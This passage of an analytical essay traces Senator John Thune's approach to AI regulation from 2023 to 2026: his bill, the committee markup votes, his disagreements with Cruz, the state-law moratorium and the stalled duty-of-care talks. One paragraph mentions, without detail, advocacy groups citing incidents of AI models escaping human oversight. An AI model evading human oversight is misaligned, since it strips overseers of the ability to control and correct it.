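Thune became majority leader in January 2025 and no longer needed Schumer to schedule a vote. More than 20 months later, he and Klobuchar had not reintroduced their bill, so Schumer's control of the floor cannot have been the only obstacle. Thune still needed a committee to approve a new version and some Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster.

The bill resurfaced in the summer of 2026. On July 30, Klobuchar said at a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week.

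Thune now talked about more serious dangers than he had in 2023. On September 14, the day President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", Thune told reporters that "Congress has a job to do". He saw "potential consequential risks" and said of the most advanced models that "Guardrails there make sense to me". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that he still urged a light touch and was working with Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, to reintroduce the bill "hopefully soon". Nine days later he said in an interview that the threats "are real", though he also complained of "fear mongering", and said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported these remarks and said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called Thune to discuss safety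 and the bill.

The new version differed a good deal from the 2023 bill. According to Kight and her colleagues, it would require companies that build frontier models to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. That brought Thune closer to the roadmap's advice to regulate by capability, although nothing shows that he got the idea there. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) described what were apparently the same talks. Negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", a legal duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. They also wanted the government to be able to block some models, with federal courts involved. Under the 2023 bill, the Commerce Department could have barred a company from deploying a critical-impact system only after an intentional violation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact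 Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

### Why the talks stalled

Within a day of the first hopeful report, senators were visibly split over how far to go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, nevertheless called the bill the most likely route to action that year. Thune told Kight that Democrats had two objections to the draft. It let companies choose whether to have their models tested before release, and Democrats wanted testing to be mandatory. Cantwell also wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power.

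His second worry is hard to reconcile with his earlier bill, which would have had the same department write binding standards for critical-impact systems. He may have been thinking of a broader power this time or changed his view. The negotiators had not released a text that would settle the question.

Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was outside the talks by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that she opposed a light-touch approach and wanted independent testing. John Barrasso of Wyoming, Thune's successor as whip, did not expect any proposal to be ready for a vote. Thune said of the bill, "we'll see if ... it gets any traction".

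Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in a September 16 letter to Thune and Schumer, calling for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The groups argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies allow, and cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight. Those incidents make the objection to voluntary testing stronger than it could have been in 2023, when critics of Thune's bill had to rely more on forecasts. The groups' demands did not address Thune's concern about giving the executive too much power.

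By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October Cantwell released her own plan for dealing with catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

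The election then removed both of the bill's main advantages. Thune will lose control of the floor in January 2027, and Klobuchar is leaving the Senate after winning the race for governor of Minnesota, CBS News reported. By early December 2026, no report had appeared that the bill had been introduced.

Senate Democrats were by then arguing about process again. On November 19 Hickenlooper, a cosponsor of Thune's 2023 bill, wrote to Schumer and to Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader. He said the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI to work alongside the existing ones (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, more oversight by existing committees and early votes on bipartisan bills, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck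 Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Hickenlooper estimated in his letter that Democrats would likely hold up to 56 seats, so whoever becomes leader will need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster of an AI bill.

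## Thune among Republicans: Rounds, Young and Cruz

Republican senators had no common position on AI in 2023 and 2024. Mike Rounds and Todd Young helped Schumer run his forums, while several of their colleagues refused to attend. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Thune's committee, opposed most new rules for AI companies, including some in Thune's bill.

### Republicans against the forums

Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Marco Rubio of Florida skipped the first forum, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans*. Graham compared it to legislators trying to solve alcohol problems by meeting with beer distributors. Rubio said it was no surprise that the heads of big companies favored regulation, "because they're the only ones who can afford to deal with regulators". Josh Hawley objected to holding the forum behind closed doors and did not want "tech moguls"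 to dictate the law.

These critics disagreed about what Congress should do instead. Graham had introduced a licensing bill with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Hawley thought licensing could be "sensible". Rubio pointed out that an American license would not control what companies did in China or India, and could put the United States at a disadvantage. Thune also opposed licensing, and his position was closer to Rubio's.

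The day after the forum, Schumer and Rounds said Republican leaders were listening to them. Rounds called Mitch McConnell "very supportive", and Schumer said House Speaker Kevin McCarthy had been "very encouraging". These were the organizers' accounts of private conversations, and McCarthy lost the speakership less than three weeks later. McConnell's support did not commit Thune, his whip, who predicted six days after the press conference that Schumer's approach would be heavy-handed.

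Attendance is better evidence of Republican interest. Schumer said about 70 senators came to the first forum, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. The Democratic side had only 51 senators, so if Schumer's count was right, around 20 Republicans must have come.

### Rounds and Young

Rounds thought that AI touched too many subjects for one agency to handle. He told reporters that several agencies and Senate committees would need to learn about it quickly, and passed on a suggestion from the forum that a group of experts from national laboratories and universities could advise them all. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, left the same meeting calling for a new regulator. The roadmap that Rounds later helped write prioritized research money and national security. An advantage of his approach was that expertise and research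 would be useful whatever rules Congress chose.

Thune had little reason to object to any of this, and by May 2024 he and Rounds, his fellow South Dakotan, also agreed about procedure. When the working group released its roadmap, Rounds said he looked forward to seeing committees address the issues "through regular order", as Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap* reported. But Thune was ready to impose legal duties on companies while the government was still building its expertise.

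At the September 2023 hearing on AI transparency, which Thune apparently missed, Young said that for each worry about AI, he wanted to ask first whether existing law already dealt with it. Experts had persuaded him that existing law would address the "vast majority" of concerns, and he said Congress should then "carefully target" the gaps (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He argued that people had exaggerated the dangers of earlier inventions, such as the printing press and film. He also said the government needed many more people who understood AI to work out how old statutes applied to it.

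The argument is strong for many everyday uses. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. The argument is weaker where nobody can tell that a program made the decision, or why, because people seldom complain about a violation they cannot see. The reports in Thune's bill would have given some of that information to the Commerce Department, but not to the applicants.

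Thune accepted Young's premise, telling the Commerce Committee in July 2024 that his bill recognized the existing law that "already addresses many of the risks posed by AI". The two senators differed on what to add to that law. Young and Cantwell sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the new AI Safety Institute at NIST a basis in law and had it develop tests and voluntary guidelines. The bill placed no new requirements on companies, while Thune's included reporting duties, standards and fines.

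Rounds, Young and Cruz are not among the sponsors listed in Thune's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). Rounds's absence means little, since every sponsor was on the Commerce Committee and he, unlike Young and Cruz, was not.

### Cruz and regulatory capture

In his opening statement at the July 31, 2024 markup, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz described what he saw as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He said that wealthy AI companies first exaggerated the dangers of their own products, then placed former employees in the government to write the rules, and applauded the result because it protected them from competition.

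The economic part of this argument is sound. Earlier that month Morgan Reed, the app developers' representative, had made a similar point to Thune, saying that licensing favors the companies with the most lawyers. Cruz could also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed the Cantwell–Young bill that week, as Transformer reported. Their support does not prove that they wanted to shut out competitors, however, and Cantwell said the bill's supporters included both Palantir, a defense contractor, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Voluntary guidelines are also a poor barrier to competition, though Cruz argued that agencies would turn them into binding rules.

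Cruz thought AI laws should be "incremental and targeted". His model was the Take It Down Act, which he had written with Amy Klobuchar, Thune's Democratic partner on the AI bill. The act made it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-made fakes, and required platforms to remove them when victims asked. It addressed a harm that was already happening to identifiable victims. It became law in May 2025, after Thune's bill had lapsed.

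Like Thune, Cruz credited light regulation of the internet with America's success. He told the committee that in three decades the US economy had grown from about the size of the European Union's to almost 50 percent larger. But many other things affected growth in that period, so the comparison cannot show how much internet policy contributed, let alone whether Cruz's version of a light touch was better than Thune's.

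### The July 2024 markup

The committee had postponed this markup several times. Axios reported beforehand that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours. One would have replaced the Cantwell–Young bill with a 10-year moratorium on federal AI regulations drawn from President Biden's executive order or from the AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document. It would also have required Congress to approve major AI rules from the Commerce Department. The amendment had no cosponsors.

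Cruz did not call it up, judging by the machine-made transcript that Forbes published with its video. He did force votes on narrower amendments. The transcript also shows how senators voted, with some errors:

| Proposal | Result | Thune | Young | Cruz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar mandatory environmental assessments of AI | Failed, 12–14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel Biden's executive order on AI | Failed, 12–14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
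| Require Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on AI regulation | Failed, 11–15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep personal data out of a federal AI research resource without the person's consent | Failed, 12–14 | Yes | No, but see below | Yes |
| Approve the CREATE AI Act | Passed, 19–7 | Yes | Yes | No |

The first three amendments were to the Cantwell–Young bill. The fourth was to Young and Martin Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to shared computing power and data. Young's "no" on that amendment does not fit the announced total, because the 14 committee members on the Democratic side had already cast 14 noes.

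Thune and Cruz differed most clearly that morning in the vote on the CREATE AI Act itself, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) confirmed was 19 to 7. Thune probably supported the bill. He is one of six Republicans who say yes in the transcript, but the official count allows for only five if every Democrat voted for it, as the transcript indicates. A list of votes from the committee would be firmer evidence. Thune was also a lead sponsor, with Ben Ray Luján, of the TEST AI Act, a bill on government facilities for testing AI, which passed in a batch of uncontroversial measures. On research, he was closer to Young and Rounds than to Cruz.

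Thune sided with Cruz on Biden's order. So did Young, even though he had spent much of the previous year working with Schumer. Cantwell objected that the order was not part of any bill before the committee.

Cruz also got some amendments adopted. Klobuchar's motion to approve the Cantwell–Young bill already included two of them, so they needed no separate vote. According to Transformer, one directed the White House to forbid federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way", or that developers should assess the systems' effects on different groups. Another bill, on independent evaluation of AI systems, included four of his amendments. The committee approved both bills by voice vote.

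### Cruz's amendment to Thune's bill

When Thune's bill came up, Cruz said it was the only AI bill on the agenda with mandatory standards and certification. He proposed limiting its enforcement to systems tied to critical infrastructure, which would have removed enforcement against companies that deployed high-impact systems. Cruz argued that banks, hospitals and colleges already answered to other regulators, and that more rules would raise their costs.

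Thune spoke against the amendment. He said the bill already excluded companies that faced similar regulation from another agency, and that he had worked with Cruz to improve that exclusion. Other companies would only have to send the Commerce Department a report on how they managed risk, without handing over data or other sensitive information. He promised to keep working on Cruz's concerns.

He also rejected Cruz's suggestion that the bill would help the administration carry out Biden's policies. He said the bill was "not at all, at all, informed by the Biden EO" but was an alternative to it, and would last longer because executive orders "come and go with every administration". Klobuchar backed him, calling the bill "narrowly tailored". The committee rejected Cruz's amendment by voice vote.

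Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, then offered an amendment to Thune's bill to stop the Federal Communications Commission from regulating political speech. The commission was considering a rule on AI in political advertisements, and Thune had signed a letter against it in June with McConnell, Cruz and Schmitt. Klobuchar, the bill's lead Democrat, opposed the amendment, which failed 14 to 12. Thune's vote is missing from the transcript. If the vote followed party lines, all but one of the Republicans supported the amendment, so Thune may well have voted for it.

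The committee then approved Thune's bill with a substitute that he and Klobuchar had written. His office's summary that day still described the same notice rule, reports and self-certification, so the main structure remained. Thune's remarks suggest that the exclusion for companies already under similar regulation was one of the parts he had changed in talks with Cruz.

### What the voice vote leaves open

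The committee also approved the bill itself by voice vote, so no record shows whether Cruz supported it, opposed it or stayed silent. When Cantwell asked for votes against the bill, the transcript shows none, although it shows one against the independent evaluation bill just before. This is only weak evidence that nobody opposed the bill, since the microphones could easily have missed a "no".

Cruz had asked for roll calls on other questions that morning and could have asked for one on this bill. He may have found the bill tolerable, or seen no point in recording a defeat on a bill by his party's whip. Four of the committee's 13 Republicans had sponsored the bill, and the voice vote does not show how many of the other nine agreed with them.

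FGS Global (2024), a consulting firm, reported Cruz's warning that he would oppose the AI bills unless their sponsors amended them before they went to the floor. The report did not single out Thune's bill, but Cruz had just said that he and its sponsors could not agree on its scope. His objection alone would have prevented passage by unanimous consent.

The bill was also delayed on the committee's side. Cantwell did not formally report it to the Senate until December 18, 2024, 20 weeks after the markup, according to Bill Sponsor's history of the bill. It reached the Senate's calendar about two weeks before that Congress ended. The reason for the delay is unknown. In a debate on a broadband bill at the markup, Thune had shown he knew that a promise of floor time meant little, remarking that nobody on the committee controlled it.

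### New duties or proven harms?

Thune thought companies should have new legal duties for a limited set of AI uses, even before anyone had shown that their systems caused serious harm. Cruz wanted Congress to wait for a specific problem and then fix it.

Cruz's best argument is that a legislature that acts before it has seen the harm has to guess which systems will cause it, and companies must pay for compliance even if the guess is wrong. Old rules are also hard to remove once companies and agencies have organized around them. The Take It Down Act avoided this guesswork because Congress could describe exactly what it wanted to stop.

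The case for acting first is stronger where a single failure could do great damage, as in a power grid. It also depends on what the law requires. Making a company report how it tests a system burdens it much less than forbidding the system, and the reports can show regulators where harm is likely. Thune said little at the markup about how the reports could help regulators. He mostly defended them as a small burden and said the framework would give companies more certainty than a series of executive orders.

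Some of Cruz's rhetoric did not apply to Thune's bill. He told the committee that "existential dangers are all theoretical", but the bill mainly covered uses such as credit, employment and policing, where harm did not depend on a future superintelligence. Cantwell replied that AI was already hurting people, for example when companies used their personal information to charge them higher prices. Her reply would not justify every duty in Thune's bill, but it does answer the claim that there was nothing yet to regulate.

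Cruz's amendment was more moderate than his speech. It would have kept enforcement for critical infrastructure, where Thune's bill was strictest, and removed it where the bill required only reports. Cruz called this "a better scope for the bill", which did not commit him to voting for it. Still, the two senators' specific disagreement was over banks, employers and hospitals, and Thune had already partly conceded the point by excluding companies that faced similar rules elsewhere.

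### The freeze on state laws

In spring 2025, with Thune leading the Senate and Cruz chairing the Commerce Committee, the House passed a budget bill with a 10-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority but requires its provisions to concern federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. The version that reached the floor would have barred states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

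Thune supported the freeze and expected "some version" of it to stay in the bill, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*. He defended it with the phrase "light touch," which he had also used for his own bill. When Axios asked how Congress could know which policies would work 10 years later, he answered, "I don't think you can." He said Congress could set basic limits and adjust them. But the freeze contained no federal limits on AI companies, and adjusting it would have required Congress to pass another law.

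Rounds made the more practical case for the freeze, arguing that AI needed "a consistent policy throughout the United States". He conceded that the main difficulty was how long Congress took to pass anything. Hawley called the freeze "terrible policy" and a giveaway to bad companies.

Marsha Blackburn, another Republican opponent, briefly agreed with Cruz on a compromise. It would have cut the freeze to five years and let states protect children online and artists' voices, as long as their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She withdrew her support a day later and, with Cantwell's backing, proposed removing the freeze. Axios (2025) reported that Cruz suggested a voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Thune and Cruz, who had both supported it, voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North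 Carolina voted against.

The freeze had more support than the vote suggests. By the time senators voted, the compromise had collapsed and the freeze was going to lose, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. The Senate passed the budget bill later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy. With a margin that narrow, Republican leaders could not risk a long fight over AI.

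Cruz promoted both this 2025 freeze and the 10-year moratorium in his 2024 amendment, but they had different targets. The 2024 amendment would have stopped federal agencies from issuing rules based on Biden's policies and left state laws alone, while the 2025 measure put pressure on states and did not restrict federal agencies. Thune's 2024 vote to cancel Biden's order shows that he shared some of the 2024 amendment's aims, but he never had to vote on the moratorium itself.

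Thune's support for the 2025 freeze fits awkwardly with his 2023 bill, which proposed federal duties without overriding state laws. In 2025 he was ready to discourage state laws with no federal duties to replace them, although he told Axios that he hoped Congress would legislate "at some point". The Senate draft of September 2026 would have combined the federal duty of care to prevent catastrophes with an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Cruz, who had called such dangers theoretical two years earlier, was by then working with Thune on the bill.
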